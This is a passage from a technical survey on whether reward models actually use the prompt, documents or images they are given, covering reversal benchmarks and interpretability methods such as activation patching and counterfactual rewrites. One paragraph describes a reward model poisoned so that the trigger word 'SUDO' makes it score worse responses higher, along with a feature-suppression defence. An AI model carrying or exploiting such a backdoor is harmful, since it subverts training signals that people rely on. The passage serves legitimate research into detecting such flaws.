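A large prompt-free margin, which Mao and colleagues call a "prejudice", is sometimes correct. Suppose two answers give the same good advice about boiling an egg, but one ends by insulting the user. The polite answer is better under almost any prompt, so nearly the whole margin should be prompt-free. If the answers instead differ only in whether they say "six" or "ten" minutes, nearly the whole margin should be prompt-related. The ideal average prompt-free share for a benchmark therefore depends on how many pairs of each kind it contains.

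Mao and colleagues' method interferes with the reward for general quality only mildly, because it keeps the prompt-free reward in the final score and just postpones or skips some pairs. RRM's ties interfere more. If the polite and the insulting egg answers both appear after a question about mortgages, RRM labels them as equally good. A developer could avoid this by leaving out the ties, which did little harm in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

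A large prompt-related share can also be harmful. For example, it would include the bonus Demir and colleagues found for matching an irrelevant race or gender.

### Avoiding stereotypes at the expense of context

*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) reports a case where a desirable general preference, avoiding stereotypes, may compete with relevance. It uses StereoSet, which pairs a short context with three possible continuations: one that fits a stereotype, one that goes against it, and one that is unrelated to the context. A reward model that avoids stereotypes should prefer the anti-stereotypical continuation to the stereotypical one, but if it also uses the context, it should usually prefer even the stereotypical continuation to the unrelated one, since an irrelevant sentence continues the context poorly.

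Four of the five models studied closely ranked the stereotypical continuation above the irrelevant one in 87 to 95 percent of pairs. The fifth, InternLM2-7B, had the strongest overall preference for anti-stereotypical continuations and ranked the irrelevant sentence higher in 56 percent of pairs. Across 16 dedicated reward models, those that avoided stereotypes more strongly tended to have a weaker preference for the coherent continuation, with a rank correlation of 0.63.

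This correlation doesn't show that reducing bias made the models less sensitive to context, because Ghazaryan and Dönmez compared existing models without retraining any. Another explanation is that some models give more weight to how predictable a sentence is. Stereotypical continuations may be more predictable than both alternatives, so those models would score worse on stereotypes and better on coherence.

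InternLM2-7B's result also depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez added an explicit instruction to continue the text, the model preferred the irrelevant sentence in about 13 percent of pairs, down from 56 percent and similar to the other four models. Its overall preference for anti-stereotypical continuations also disappeared, falling from 59 to about 45 percent. Without the instruction, the model may not have treated the task as continuing a text.

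## Preference pairs whose right answer depends on the context

The most informative closely related prompts change which of two responses is better. A tester scores both responses under one context, then changes the context so that the worse response becomes the better one and scores both again. A reward model that uses the context should now score that response higher. Both contexts can be ordinary text with nothing erased, so an unusual input is unlikely to explain the result.

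In the earlier egg example, the better answer is "six minutes" if the user asks for a soft yolk and "ten minutes" if the user asks for a hard one.

### A floor of exactly 50 percent

As with "Red" and "Blue" in the rainbow example, a prompt-blind model gets one of the two comparisons right in every reversal, so its accuracy is exactly 50 percent on any sample. A model that guesses at random also averages 50 percent, but it could easily score 55 percent on 100 reversals by chance.

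A reward model that ignores the context is guaranteed to score 50 percent only if the test includes both halves of every reversal and the model never gives the two responses equal scores. If ties count as errors, a model that scores every response the same gets 0 percent. Giving half a point for each tie raises its score to 50 percent.

The floor doesn't depend on why the model prefers one response. That response may be longer, more polite or more accurate, but a model that prefers it under both contexts gains nothing overall.

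Testers can also count the reversals in which both comparisons are right. A prompt-blind model gets none of these and a random guesser gets a quarter. Let a be the accuracy, p the share of reversals with both comparisons right, and q the share with both wrong. Each remaining reversal has one right, so:

a = p + (1 − p − q)/2, which gives p − q = 2a − 1

Since q can't be negative and p + q can't exceed 1, p lies between 2a − 1 and a. At 70 percent accuracy, the model therefore followed the context completely in 40 to 70 percent of the reversals.

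### Criteria and scenarios that reverse a preference

Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, built the first large public dataset of this kind for reward models. They observed that human raters agree on only about 65 percent of preference pairs, partly because the prompt leaves so much unspecified. For example, the better answer to a medical question may depend on whether the user is a doctor. They therefore propose stating such context explicitly and judging the responses under it.

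They support this with a bound on the model's error. Let M(c) be the ideal margin under the true context c, m(c) the model's margin under it, and m(ĉ) the model's margin under a guessed context ĉ. Then:

|M(c) − m(ĉ)| ≤ |M(c) − m(c)| + |m(c) − m(ĉ)|

The first term on the right is the model's error when it has the true context, and the second is the effect of guessing the context wrongly. If a model ignores the context, the second term is zero, so better guesses about what the user wants can't reduce its error.

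Pitis and colleagues created the Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR) dataset by giving GPT-4 Turbo 42,000 prompts with no single correct answer. For each prompt, they asked it for two reasonable criteria and two good responses, with each response better under a different criterion. The instructions ruled out direct opposites such as "concise" and "detailed". For an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza, one criterion asks for nutritional and historical facts, and the other asks for the economic impact on the food industry.

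GPT-4 Turbo then wrote a scenario for each criterion, meant to imply the criterion without stating it. In the pizza example, one student is writing for a nutrition class and another for a business competition. Two rounds of filtering left 10,167 paired samples for training and 1,000 for testing. In a blind check of 100 samples of each type, people chose the intended response 97 percent of the time when given the criterion and 95 percent when given the scenario.

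The table gives accuracies in percent. Preference Bench, an older dataset, also includes a criterion with each pair, but which response is better rarely depends on the criterion.

| Model | RPR, criterion | RPR, scenario | Preference Bench, no criterion | Preference Bench, with criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM (13B) | 87.6 | 77.3 | 88.8 | 91.0 |
| Mistral RM (7B) | 86.7 | 74.9 | 89.4 | 91.5 |
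| Llama 3 Instruct (70B) | 92.5 | 81.1 | 91.6 | 92.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1 | 74.8 | 85.4 | 86.0 |
| Mistral CARM (7B), trained on RPR | 98.5 | 96.2 | 91.3 | 91.9 |

UltraRM scores 91.0 percent on Preference Bench with the criterion and 88.8 percent without it, so its high score is weak evidence that it uses the criterion. On RPR, the nine models tested scored between 49.4 and 52.3 percent without any context. If the reversals were perfectly balanced, a model that scores responses separately could not exceed 50 percent without context, so the comparisons were probably not perfectly paired, but the imbalance is small.

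All the models clearly used the context, but not always when it conflicted with an ordinary preference. Pitis and colleagues took pairs from Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes on chatbot answers, and added an instruction to rate bad responses higher, so the answer that people had voted for should now lose. UltraRM still scored that answer higher 71.9 percent of the time, compared with 77.1 percent without the instruction.

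Those two figures approximate a reversal test. UltraRM was right 77.1 percent of the time under the original prompts and 28.1 percent under the reversed instruction. Its average of 52.6 percent is barely above the 50 percent that a model ignoring the instruction would get. The same calculation gives 66 percent for GPT-4 Turbo. Asking for bad answers is unusual and may not occur in a reward model's training data, so this result is less worrying than a similar failure on RPR would be.

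Training on reversals improved accuracy. Mistral CARM is Mistral RM after further training on about 34,000 samples, mostly from RPR or a general preference dataset. It scores 98.5 percent on RPR, partly because it was trained on data from the same generator. Multifaceted Bench provides better evidence because other researchers wrote its contexts, which are system prompts. Accuracy there rose from 67.9 to 78.7 percent.

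A context can also reverse a model's default preferences across many prompts. Pitis and colleagues wrote five user profiles and had GPT-4 Turbo label the RPR test pairs as each user would. CARM agreed with the third user's labels 31.3 percent of the time without that user's profile and 81.5 percent of the time with it.

### Four responses and a prompt for each

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) extends the reversal from two responses to four. Its benchmark has 1,097 items in chat, writing, reasoning and safety. The four responses to each item come from a pool of seven language models and differ in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. Each trait has five levels, and any two responses must differ by at least eight levels in total.

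A language model then reads all four responses and writes a prompt for each one that makes it the most suitable of the four. In one safety item, the question is what armed robbery is. A terse, formal answer suits a request for a precise legal definition, and a long, casual answer suits a request from someone preparing a safety workshop for teenagers. Each prompt also has two paraphrases, so each item has 12 prompts.

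Each pair of responses appears twice, once with a prompt for which the first is better and once with a prompt for which the second is better, so a prompt-blind model that gives no ties again gets 50 percent of the pairwise comparisons right. It always picks the same one of the four responses, so its best-of-four accuracy is 25 percent. Zhou and Li also measure how often all three wordings of a prompt produce the same ranking, and a prompt-blind model scores 100 percent on this measure.

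The best scalar model was Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B:

| Domain | Pairwise accuracy | Best of four | Same ranking under all wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 73.1% | 56.1% | 61.2% |
| Writing | 67.7% | 45.2% | 55.3% |
| Reasoning | 65.9% | 42.0% | 58.7% |
| Safety | 73.2% | 53.4% | 56.6% |
| Average | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
| Prompt-blind model | 50% | 25% | 100% |

When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski put a random prompt before the response, this same model's scores fell by more than three standard deviations, so it can clearly detect when a response belongs to another conversation. But when it has to choose among four on-topic responses, it picks the wrong one about half the time.

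A model can rank responses consistently without ranking them accurately. Two models tuned with direct preference optimisation gave the same ranking under all wordings 56 and 59 percent of the time, about as often as the best scalar model. But their pairwise accuracies were only 54 and 55 percent, so some of that consistency may come from rankings that hardly depend on the prompt. Qwen3-235B, a much larger judge, matched the best scalar model on accuracy when it ranked all four responses at once, but it gave the same ranking under all wordings only 16 percent of the time.

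Qwen2.5-7B was used as a judge that scores one response at a time. It got 43.8 percent on pairs and 20.0 percent on best of four, both lower than a model that ignores the prompt would get. This is probably because of ties, since Zhou and Li count a comparison as correct only if the right response scores strictly higher.

The best scalar model was least accurate on reasoning. Zhou and Li suggest that mathematical derivations and code explanations leave less room for differences in style. If so, the model's accuracy may be lower there because the responses are more similar, even if it uses the prompt equally well in all four domains.

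### Documents as context

Sometimes the deciding context is a document, such as a passage that a search system retrieved or an article to summarise. Xu, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Does Context Matter?*, built ContextualJudgeBench to test judges on such cases. It has 2,000 pairs in eight groups, and the rules for choosing a winner apply in a fixed order:

1. If one response declines to answer, it wins only when the document lacks the answer.
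2. If both answer, the one that the document supports wins.
3. If both are equally supported, the more complete one wins.
4. If they are also equally complete, the more concise one wins.

Some pairs come from existing human ratings. For the others, a language model wrote or altered a response so that it broke one of the rules.

In *RAGferee*, Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues used the same benchmark to test scalar reward models they trained for questions with retrieved documents. The table compares OpenAI's o1, the best judge in the original experiment, with the best ordinary scalar model and the best RAGferee model. A judge must pick the right response in both orders, so random guessing would score 25 percent, compared with 50 percent for a scalar model. o1's results therefore cannot safely be compared with those of the other two models.

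| Kind of pair | o1 | Skywork, 27B | RAGferee, 24B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, answerable | 96.0 | 88.8 | 92.4 |
| Refusal, unanswerable | 48.4 | 23.2 | 81.6 |
| Faithfulness, questions | 84.4 | 76.8 | 87.2 |
| Faithfulness, summaries | 59.2 | 61.2 | 75.6 |
| Completeness, questions | 48.4 | 64.4 | 65.6 |
| Completeness, summaries | 63.7 | 69.7 | 65.3 |
| Conciseness, questions | 15.3 | 43.5 | 76.5 |
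| Conciseness, summaries | 27.0 | 49.6 | 57.0 |
| Overall | 55.3 | 59.7 | 75.2 |

These results date from 2025, and newer judges may well do better than o1.

ContextualJudgeBench gives each pair only one document, so it isn't a true reversal test, and we can't know in advance what a model that ignored the documents would score. The two refusal groups come closest to one, because the correct choice is the answer in one group and the refusal in the other. A model that always preferred an answer would score 100 and 0 percent. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork model scored 92.8 and 8.0 percent, an average of 50.4, so it seems to have preferred answers almost regardless of the document. The RAGferee model averaged 87.0 percent. The two groups use different questions from different datasets, so 50 percent is only a rough estimate of what a model that ignored the documents would average.

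The other groups are easier to get right without reading the document. In the conciseness pairs about questions, the right response averages 116 tokens and the wrong one 281, so a model that always chose the shorter response would do very well. The common bias towards longer responses would lower a model's score severely, which may explain o1's 15.3 percent.

General knowledge can help a reward model judge the faithfulness pairs when the false claim is also false in the real world. Style can also reveal the right answer. In one published example about the 2015 NBA draft, the wrong response adds a claim about the Los Angeles Lakers that the document doesn't support, but it also says the same thing about the Minnesota Timberwolves twice in a row. A model could reject it for the repetition alone.

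Xu, Bansal and colleagues checked whether judges reached the right verdict for the right reason. They had GPT-4o read the explanations from six judges and decide whether each had applied the correct rule. Accuracy fell by about 20 points on average when only verdicts that passed this check counted as correct. Judges mostly used the right rule for refusals and faithfulness but often did not for completeness and conciseness. An explanation may not describe how the judge reached its verdict, so the 20-point drop is at best an estimate.

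### How RAGferee builds its pairs

Coman and colleagues needed only 4,000 training pairs, which they built from MS MARCO, a dataset of search questions with retrieved passages. Several language models answered each question, and another model labelled the answers. When the passages contain the answer, the chosen response answers the question with claims the passages support, while the rejected one misses the question or makes unsupported claims. When the passages don't contain the answer, the chosen response says so and the rejected one tries to answer anyway.

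About 10 percent of the pairs are of this second type. They are deliberately hard, because the model receives relevant passages but lacks a passage needed for the answer. Coman and colleagues also balanced how often each language model's responses were chosen and rejected, so that recognising a model's style would help less.

They then trained the same models on pairs without the documents, and overall accuracy on ContextualJudgeBench fell from 70–76 percent to 52–57 percent. This is good evidence that the documents mattered for learning. It doesn't show how much a finished RAGferee model relies on the document it is given, for the same reason that a partial-input baseline doesn't.

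MS MARCO would suit a real reversal test. A tester could keep the same question, answer and refusal, and score both responses with the crucial passage present and then with it missing. The answer should score higher when the passage is present, and the refusal should score higher when it is missing. The restaurant table in D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' data could be used the same way, because moving one restaurant out of Paris would make the original count of two correct.

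### What happens as the context grows

Longer documents made judging harder when responses were long, but not when they were short. Xu, Bansal and colleagues averaged the accuracy of six strong judges, grouped by document and response length. With responses of over 256 tokens, accuracy fell from 58 percent for the shortest documents to 21 percent for the longest. With the shortest responses, it rose from 57 to 64 percent. Response length mattered more than document length overall, though the longest responses probably come mostly from the conciseness pairs, which judges found hard anyway.

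*LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tests much longer inputs. Its benchmark, Long-RewardBench, has 1,900 items with contexts of up to 128,000 tokens. The items cover long documents, summaries, citations, code, mathematics, safety and learning from examples in the prompt. About half are pairs, and the rest require ranking two to four responses. An automatic score against a reference answer determines which response is better.

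In half the pairs, both responses come from the same language model. Tang and colleagues made one worse by changing the model's input, for example by cutting part of the document or adding thousands of irrelevant tokens. A summary of half an article may read well, so the judge needs the whole article to see what is missing. In the other pairs, the responses come from two different models, and a judge may recognise the stronger model's writing without the context. The safety pairs need the context even less, since a dangerous answer often looks dangerous by itself.

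An early experiment with four judges gave alarming results. On questions about a single document, one judge was right almost every time when the context was under 1,000 tokens, but all four fell below 50 percent at 4,000. The full benchmark is less uniform:

| Judge | 4K tokens | 16K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 74.9% | 44.5% | 45.7% | 36.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 61.4% | 59.6% | 69.8% | 80.8% |
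| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.9% | 57.5% | 64.7% | 80.9% |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-8B | 41.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The rise for Qwen and Gemini may come from the mix of tasks. Questions about a single document make up 45 percent of the benchmark's items at 128K but only 4 percent at 4K, where summary and safety tasks are more common.

A judge that ignores the context would still pick a winner and would often be right, so scores far below 50 percent are not a sign that a judge ignores the context. OffsetBias accepts only about 8,000 tokens, so it can't process the input at 16K. Tang and colleagues also found judges that gave their verdict in the wrong format or wrote an explanation that contradicted the verdict.

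Their training method addresses these failures. A strong model judges the responses using only the key passages, and the researchers then put back the irrelevant text to make a long training example with a reliable label. A second stage rewards explanations that agree with the verdict. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on pairs rose from 38.4 to 62.1 percent on average, and from 25.2 to 87.0 percent at 128K.

A version of the same method raised two scalar models' scores on the whole benchmark by only 2 to 3 points. A scalar model has no output format to get wrong, so much of the judges' improvement may come from better formatting. Tang and colleagues give other reasons for the smaller gains, including that strong scalar models had less room to improve. Before this training, the best scalar model they tested, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 80.5 percent on pairs of summaries but 64.6 percent on questions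 about long documents.

### Images

A multimodal reward model can ignore an image just as a text model can ignore a prompt. If the question is "What colour is the banana?", a model that scores "yellow" higher than "green" will usually be right without using the image. Training pairs can reinforce this when a language model makes the rejected answer by inserting an error into a correct one, because the error may sound less likely even without the image.

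Adding a second photograph turns the planes example from Wadhawan and colleagues' data into a reversal test. The reward model should prefer "There are four planes visible in the image" with the original picture and "six" with a picture of six planes. A model that judges from the text alone scores 50 percent, however well it guesses what typical photographs show. If the test used only the original picture, good guesses could raise that model's score above 50 percent.

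A model that fails might be using the image but unable to count the planes. The tester can check by replacing each image with a sentence giving the number of planes. If the preference now reverses correctly, the model can use context supplied as text, and the problem is more likely to be its vision or its use of images.

### Ignoring the context or misunderstanding it

With text, too, a score near 50 percent on reversals can come from a model that ignores the context or from one that reads it and draws the wrong conclusion. In RPR, the criterion and scenario versions have the same responses and the same right answers, but every model not trained on RPR did worse with scenarios, by between 4 and 15 points. Human accuracy fell by only 2 points. A model that follows the criterion but not the scenario evidently can use added context but fails to work out what the scenario implies.

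The margins help separate the two explanations. If a model ignores the context, its margin stays the same when the context changes, but if it misinterprets the context, the margin may change a lot, sometimes in the wrong direction.

A reward model can also pick the right answer just by matching words. In the pizza example, the business student wants to highlight "economic benefits", and the right response promises to examine "the economic benefits of pineapple on pizza", so a program that counted shared words would pick it. The egg question is a better test in this respect because neither answer mentions the yolk.

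Most of these contexts are also artificial. Language models wrote both the contexts and the responses in RPR and RMGAP. RPR is mainly in English, and RMGAP is entirely in English. Pitis and colleagues acknowledge that avoiding ambiguous samples made the right answer fairly easy to see. Real users seldom state a criterion that clearly separates two answers, so a model could do well on stated criteria and still miss what an ordinary user plainly wants.

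A tester can keep the same two responses and make the context increasingly explicit, first describing a scenario, then stating a criterion, and finally naming the better response. The final version doesn't test judgement, but if the reward margin between the responses still doesn't change, poor comprehension can't plausibly explain why.

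## Testing explanations of a reward score

A preference that reverses when the context changes shows that the model used the context, but not how. Explanation methods try to show how. Some divide the score among the network's components. Others attribute it to a property of the response, described in plain English, as generative judges do when they write out their reasons. Any of these explanations can be wrong, and the usual way to check one is to change the supposed cause and score the response again.

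### Splitting the score among components

The scalar head makes it easy to divide a score among the parts of the network. Each layer has two components. An attention component lets each token's vector take in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward component, or MLP, then processes each vector by itself. Both add their output to the existing vector instead of replacing it. The last token's final vector is therefore the sum of its starting vector e₀ and the outputs c₁ to cₙ of all the components. The head multiplies this sum by its weights φ and adds a constant b, so the score splits in the same way:

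r = φᵀe₀ + φᵀc₁ + … + φᵀcₙ + b

A model with 32 layers has 64 such components. *reward-lens* calculates each component's contribution to the scores of both responses in a preference pair and takes the difference. If the last MLP contributes 2.1 points to the score of the six-minute egg answer and 1.6 to the ten-minute answer, it contributes 0.5 to the margin.

Before the final vector reaches the head, Llama models rescale it by an amount that depends on the whole vector. The contributions therefore add up to the real score only if we treat that amount as fixed.

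In the two 8-billion-parameter models that *reward-lens* examines, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B and ArmoRM, the last MLP was one of the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of every 200 pairs. When the library applied the head's weights to the vectors at earlier layers, the Skywork model's margin reached half its final size only about 90 percent of the way through the network. ArmoRM's margin reached half its final size 64 to 78 percent of the way through, depending on the type of pair.

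These numbers show where the network added points to the score, but it may have computed which answer was better somewhere else. The last MLP might add its points only because an attention component in layer 12 moved information about the soft yolk to the last token. That attention component could add no points itself and still be essential. The split also can't separate the prompt's effect from the response's, because by the last token every component's output may depend on both.

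### Copying activations from one run into another

Activation patching tests a component by replacing its output. *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026) describes it as one of the foundational techniques for finding which parts of a language model affect a prediction. For a preference pair, it works like this:

1. Run the reward model on the rejected response and save one component's output at every token.
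2. Run the model on the chosen response, but put the saved output in place of that component's own.
3. Let the later layers compute as usual, and record how much the score changes.

A large fall suggests that the chosen response's high score depends on that component's normal output. Copying the component's output from the chosen run into the rejected one tests whether it is enough to raise the lower score. These two tests correspond roughly to comprehensiveness and sufficiency, applied to parts of the network instead of parts of the text.

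If contributions were a good guide to causes, the components with the largest contributions would also have the largest patching effects. *reward-lens* ranked the 64 components both ways and calculated Spearman's correlation between the rankings:

| Pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | 0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | 0.075 |
| Average | −0.256 | −0.027 |

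Each row is the first preference pair in its category, so each average comes from only three pairs. Patching all 64 components takes about 30 minutes per pair, compared with about 10 seconds for computing the contributions, which may be why the comparison is so small. Two of the Skywork correlations and one of ArmoRM's have p-values below 0.05, but those tests use the 64 components as the sample, so they don't show whether the correlations would hold for other pairs.

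These three examples are enough to show that contributions and patching effects can disagree badly on a particular pair, but far too few to estimate how much they disagree in general or to tell whether Skywork's negative average is due to chance.

ArmoRM's result is harder still to interpret because the model has no single set of head weights. It produces 19 scores for different qualities, and a gate weights them based on the prompt. The library uses the plain average of the 19 sets of head weights, so the contributions it computes don't add up to ArmoRM's actual score. They also leave out the gate, which is the most obvious way for this model to use its context. Under a new prompt, two responses could keep the same 19 scores but swap ranks because the gate gives more weight to a quality on which the response that had ranked lower does better.

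An intervention can also agree with a contribution just because of how the score is computed. *reward-lens* finds directions in the Skywork model's activations for six concepts, such as agreement and verbosity, and adds increasing amounts of each to see how the score responds. The score rises in a straight line, which the library's author takes as a strong sign that the model represents the concept as a direction. But for all six concepts, the slope is between 2.8 and 2.95 times the cosine similarity between the concept's direction and the head's weights. Adding the direction close to the output, where the score is a weighted sum by design, should produce a nearly constant ratio like this. If the directions were added there, the straight lines mostly reflect their similarity to the head's weights.

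### Why the early layers have such large effects

On the Skywork helpfulness pair, the last three MLPs made the largest contributions, at 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 points. Patching had its largest effects early in the network. Swapping the output of the first MLP changed the score by 30.31 points, the second MLP by 11.53 and the first attention component by 6.09. Patching the last MLPs had effects near zero.

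*reward-lens* attributes this to redundancy. When a late component loses its normal output, parallel paths can make up for it, but nothing later in the network can repair damage to the first layers. This explanation is plausible for most components, but not for the last MLP, since no component comes after it to compensate.

The way the library copies activations may explain more. It swaps a component's output across the whole sequence, but if the two inputs differ in length, it copies only as many positions as the shorter one has. Suppose the chosen input has 120 tokens and the rejected one has 90. The library replaces the last MLP's output at the first 90 positions, but the head computes the score from the vector at token 120. No attention component follows the MLP to carry the change to that token, so the effect on the score is exactly zero, whatever the MLP contributes. If the swap reaches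 the final token, its effect should be close to the difference between the MLP's contributions in the two runs, so a small effect would mean the contributions were similar.

Swapping the first MLP has the opposite problem, because it alters the input to every later layer at every position where the two responses differ. For example, if position 40 holds "water" in one response and "however" in the other, the swap combines the starting vector for "water" with an MLP output computed for "however", a mixture that did not occur in training.

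If swapping the first MLP only made the chosen response look like the rejected one, the score should fall by about the margin between them. The Skywork model's average margin on helpfulness pairs was 6.4 points, and a change of 30 points is nearly five times that. This pair may have had an unusually wide margin, but it is more likely that the patched input resembled neither response. *reward-lens* includes a check that flags activations far from those in normal runs, and a tester should use it before interpreting any large effect.

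Pairs of nearly identical answers would avoid most of this. For example, the answers with "four planes" and "six planes" probably have the same number of tokens, so every position lines up and the swap reaches the final token.

### Patching between two prompts

Swapping activations between two responses to the same prompt can't test how the model processes the prompt. In a left-to-right model, the two runs have identical activations until the first token where the responses differ. For the egg answers, the identical activations cover the whole question and the words "Boil the egg for". Copying them from one run to the other has no effect, even if the model relies on the question completely.

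To test the context, the two runs need different prompts and the same response. "How long should I boil an egg for a soft yolk?" and the same question with "hard" should have equal numbers of tokens, so their positions line up. The tester saves the vectors of the prompt tokens from the run with the hard-yolk question, copies them into the run with the soft-yolk question at a chosen layer, and lets the rest of the network continue. Doing this for both answers gives a margin, which removes any prompt offset. With invented numbers, the results might be:

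| Where the prompt's vectors are swapped | Margin of "six" over "ten" |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.8 |
| Before layer 1 | −0.6 |
| After layer 10 | −0.5 |
| After layer 20 | 0.6 |
| After layer 32 | 0.8 |

Swapping before layer 1 is the same as changing the question, so it gives the margin for a hard yolk. Swapping after the last layer has no effect because the score comes only from the last token. In this example, the margin changes mostly between layers 10 and 20, which shows that the information reaches the response tokens mostly in those layers. If the model didn't use the difference between "soft" and "hard" for these answers, the margin would be 0.8 in every row.

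The second row is just a prompt swap, which needs no access to the network's activations, so patching adds little to a test of whether a model uses its context. Patching becomes useful afterwards, for finding where the model uses the context and whether several kinds of prompt affect the score through the same components. The functions in *reward-lens* take one prompt and two responses, so a tester would have to adapt them.

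*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) includes a case where a small change to the prompt alone reverses a preference. The reward model was trained on data poisoned so that adding "SUDO" to the end of the prompt makes it score the worse response higher. The model's scores do depend on the prompt, but in an undesirable way.

The researchers look for the cause with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that translates activations into a much longer list of features, most of them zero for any given input. They average these features over the response tokens, pick the ones that rise most when an edit is present, and suppress them. The edits include the trigger word, paraphrases, and added phrases such as "This response is helpful and safe". They report that suppressing the features substantially reduced wrong preferences on tests of harmlessness and hallucination. If suppressing a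 set of features restores the right preference, those features played a part in the reversal. But this doesn't show what the features represent, because they were selected only by how much they rise.

### Explaining a preference by rewriting the responses

Most people would rather have a high score explained by a reason like "it refuses to help with something dangerous" than by a list of MLPs. Jiang and colleagues test such reasons by rewriting responses along 15 attributes, including helpfulness, harmlessness, relevance and verbosity. For each attribute, GPT-4o identifies the relevant words in a pair of responses, then makes the preferred response worse on that attribute or the other response better, changing as little else as possible.

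This produces 30 rewritten responses for each pair. A rewrite that reverses the reward model's preference is a counterfactual, which suggests that the attribute mattered. A rewrite that leaves the preference unchanged is a semifactual. People can understand both kinds, so together they describe roughly where the model's preference would reverse.

Jiang and colleagues tried this on three small reward models, two with 0.4 billion parameters and one with 1.4 billion. They found at least one reversal from each side of a pair in 69 percent of comparisons about harmlessness, 80 percent about helpfulness and 33 percent from HelpSteer2. When GPT-4o made 15 random rewrites per response instead, the figures were 22, 21 and 4 percent. HelpSteer2 may have been harder partly because they used only pairs in which one response was better on every rated quality, and such pairs probably have wide margins.

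One result supports the method. Only one of the two models with the same architecture had trained on the harmlessness data. Its preferences reversed most often when a rewrite made a response more harmful, less sensitive or less neutral, or made it answer a question the original had avoided.

The method can also distinguish between models that prefer the same response. In one pair, both models preferred the response that kept the owner of a phone number private. For the model without harmlessness training, the five rewrites that lowered the score most all reversed its preference, including one that only made the response less assertive. For the other model, only the rewrites that changed sensitivity and informativeness did so among the top five. Jiang and colleagues conclude that this second model's preference had a more trustworthy basis.

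How often an attribute reverses preferences is an imperfect measure of its effect on the score, because it also depends on the model's margins. A reversal requires the score to change by more than the margin, so a model with small margins will have more reversals for every attribute. The largest of the three models was much more sensitive than the others to every improvement of the rejected responses in HelpSteer2, a pattern that smaller margins would produce. Reporting the change in score divided by the model's average margin would help separate the attribute's effect from the effect of small margins.

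### Adding and removing the supposed reason

A fixed list of attributes can miss the actual reason for a score. *RewardExplainer* instead trains a language model to write explanations from the prompt and the two responses. The language model first learns from about 4,800 examples labelled by GPT-4o, then from explanations that passed or failed a test on the reward model.

That test has two directions. If the explanation is that the reward model rewards "explicit structure", another language model adds structure to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its score, and removes structure from the higher-scoring response, which should lower its score. The table shows the percentage of explanations that passed in both directions, based on three explanations for each of 300 new pairs.

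| Reward model | Attributes chosen from a fixed list | GPT-4o | RewardExplainer, best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM | 21.1 | 35.6 | 48.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 23.1 | 35.0 | 41.4 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 19.2 | 38.1 | 45.3 |

The first column of results is a little unfair to Jiang and colleagues because GPT-4o guesses which three of their attributes matter, whereas their own method finds out by testing all 15.

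Even the best explainer fails the two-way test more than half the time, although its explanations do well on a weaker test. For FsfairX, an evaluator told to judge the two responses by the explanation alone picked the higher-scoring one 92 percent of the time. This test is weaker because an explanation can describe the preferred response accurately without identifying why it scored higher. If that response is both better organised and more accurate, the explanation "it is well organised" leads the evaluator to pick it whether or not the model rewards organisation.

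The test is also easy to pass, because only the direction of the change in score counts. A rise of 0.01 passes just as a rise of 5 does. The test also has no baseline for edits unrelated to the explanation. *RewardExplainer* makes random edits, but uses them only to compare the quality of the rewriting. If an editor tends to polish the text slightly, many additions will raise the score whatever they add.

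In two published examples, the edit changes more than the feature being tested. The first prompt contains the statement "FM systems are used for entertainment", followed by a question about what is used for entertainment. The proposed explanation is that the reward model gives higher scores to responses that mention their source, so the editor changes "FM system" to "According to the statement, FM systems." The score rises from −1.82 to −0.62, but the edit has also corrected "system" to "systems". In the second example, the editor replaces an irrelevant question about waves on the moon with one asking which type of wave the user means, and the score rises by 2.5 points. Removing a similar offer to clarify from the better response lowers its score by only 0.3.

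*RATE* (2024) partly corrects for side effects like these. It rewrites a response to change one attribute, then rewrites the result to change the attribute back. If rewriting had no side effects, the second rewrite should score the same as the original. Comparing the two rewrites with each other cancels side effects common to both, such as a more polished style, but not those that occur in only one direction.

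### Reasons that mention the prompt

None of these rewriting tests changes the prompt, so a reason can pass them and still be misleading about whether the model uses the context. One general preference that *RewardExplainer* found in RM-Mistral-7B is for responses that "answer the user's request plainly and upfront". A reward model that ignored the request could have the same preference, because short, direct sentences look plain and upfront whatever the user asked. Jiang and colleagues' relevance attribute has the same weakness. Their rewrites make a response irrelevant by inserting unrelated content, which a model may penalize because it clashes with the rest of the response.

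RM-Mistral-7B also appears to reward responses for repeating details from the prompt. In one example, the user says that a model used to be 68% accurate and asks what to expect after an update. The plain answer is "You can expect around 70% accuracy." The padded one begins "Given the previous 68% accuracy and the expected improvement after the update". The reward model may be using the context, or it may only favor sentences that start that way. Changing 68 to 58 in the response would test this, since a model that compares the response with the prompt should lower its score. Changing the figure in the prompt and leaving the response alone would be an even better test.

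The explanations did help with training. *RewardExplainer* used them to create rejected responses with suspicious features, then trained the reward models further. On a benchmark's examples of off-topic responses, FsfairX's accuracy rose from 53.5 to 73.0 percent. However, training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 69.5 percent, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the explanations.

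### Reasons written by judges

A generative judge gives its reasons before its verdict, but those reasons may not explain the verdict. Chen and colleagues tested what happens to the reasons during training. Their judge, RightDiff, lists the differences between two responses before it picks a winner. After training it on 50,000 worked examples, they continued with reinforcement learning in several ways. One version got a reward for every correct verdict, whatever its reasons. The full version's reward for a correct verdict was a score for how well its listed differences matched a reference list, and its reward for a wrong verdict was 0.

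They tested the results on pairs from HelpSteer3 on which human annotators agreed, using another language model to write out the decisive differences for each pair:

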